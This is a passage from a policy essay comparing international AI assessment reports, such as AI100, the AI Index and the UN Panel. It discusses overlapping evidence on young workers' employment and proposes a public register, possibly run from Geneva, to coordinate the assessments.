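| AI100, Stanford | Every five years | A long view across society | It includes recommendations |
| AI Index, Stanford | Yearly | Data series on research, investment and use | Much of the data comes from other organisations |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, UK | First published in December 2025 | Results of government tests | The same institute houses the Safety Report's secretariat |
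| OECD company reporting | Continuing | Developers' accounts of how they manage risk | The companies write the answers |
| EU scientific panel under the AI Act | As needed | Expert alerts to the EU regulator | It serves one jurisdiction |

Different assessments can rest on the same evidence. Infobae reports AI100's figure for American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI does part of the work. By June 2026, their employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people the same age in less affected jobs. In July, the UN Panel put the gap at roughly 15%. The two figures are probably successive results from the same line of research, but a labour ministry could easily mistake them for findings from separate studies that confirm each other. Both reports also cite Danish research that found almost no effect.

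The Hugging Face attack appears in both AI100 and the UN Panel's brief, and will no doubt appear in the next Safety Report. All three accounts will depend largely on the same few investigations.

Agreements between pairs of organisations soon become unmanageable. With *n* assessments, the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Two reports need one agreement, but adding the five publications in the table would bring the number to 21, one for each pair. The detailed procedure for comparing findings and explaining contradictions is therefore practical only for the Safety Report and the UN Panel's reports, which have the widest international backing and overlap the most.

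For the others, a public register would be enough. Each of the seven organisations would make one entry listing the questions its assessment covers, the evidence cut-off date, the main sources, the next publication date and whether it recommends policies. A ministry could then see when two figures come from the same study, and the two main teams could check who is already working on a subject before they start.

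Switzerland could run the register as part of its summit preparations. In the statement *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider promises to help people, especially communities with few resources, find their way through the many AI forums, and names two Geneva organisations, the DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform, as partners. The platform already runs Digital Watch, which follows AI negotiations, so it has some of the staff and routines the register would need.

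The two main reports should also use national and regional assessments as sources. A government that tests models or surveys its own employers produces evidence that an international panel cannot collect, and both reports' teams can check it like any other study. The register's staff should only record what each assessment covers. If they ranked or summarised the findings, they would be writing another assessment, and governments would argue about its authors too.
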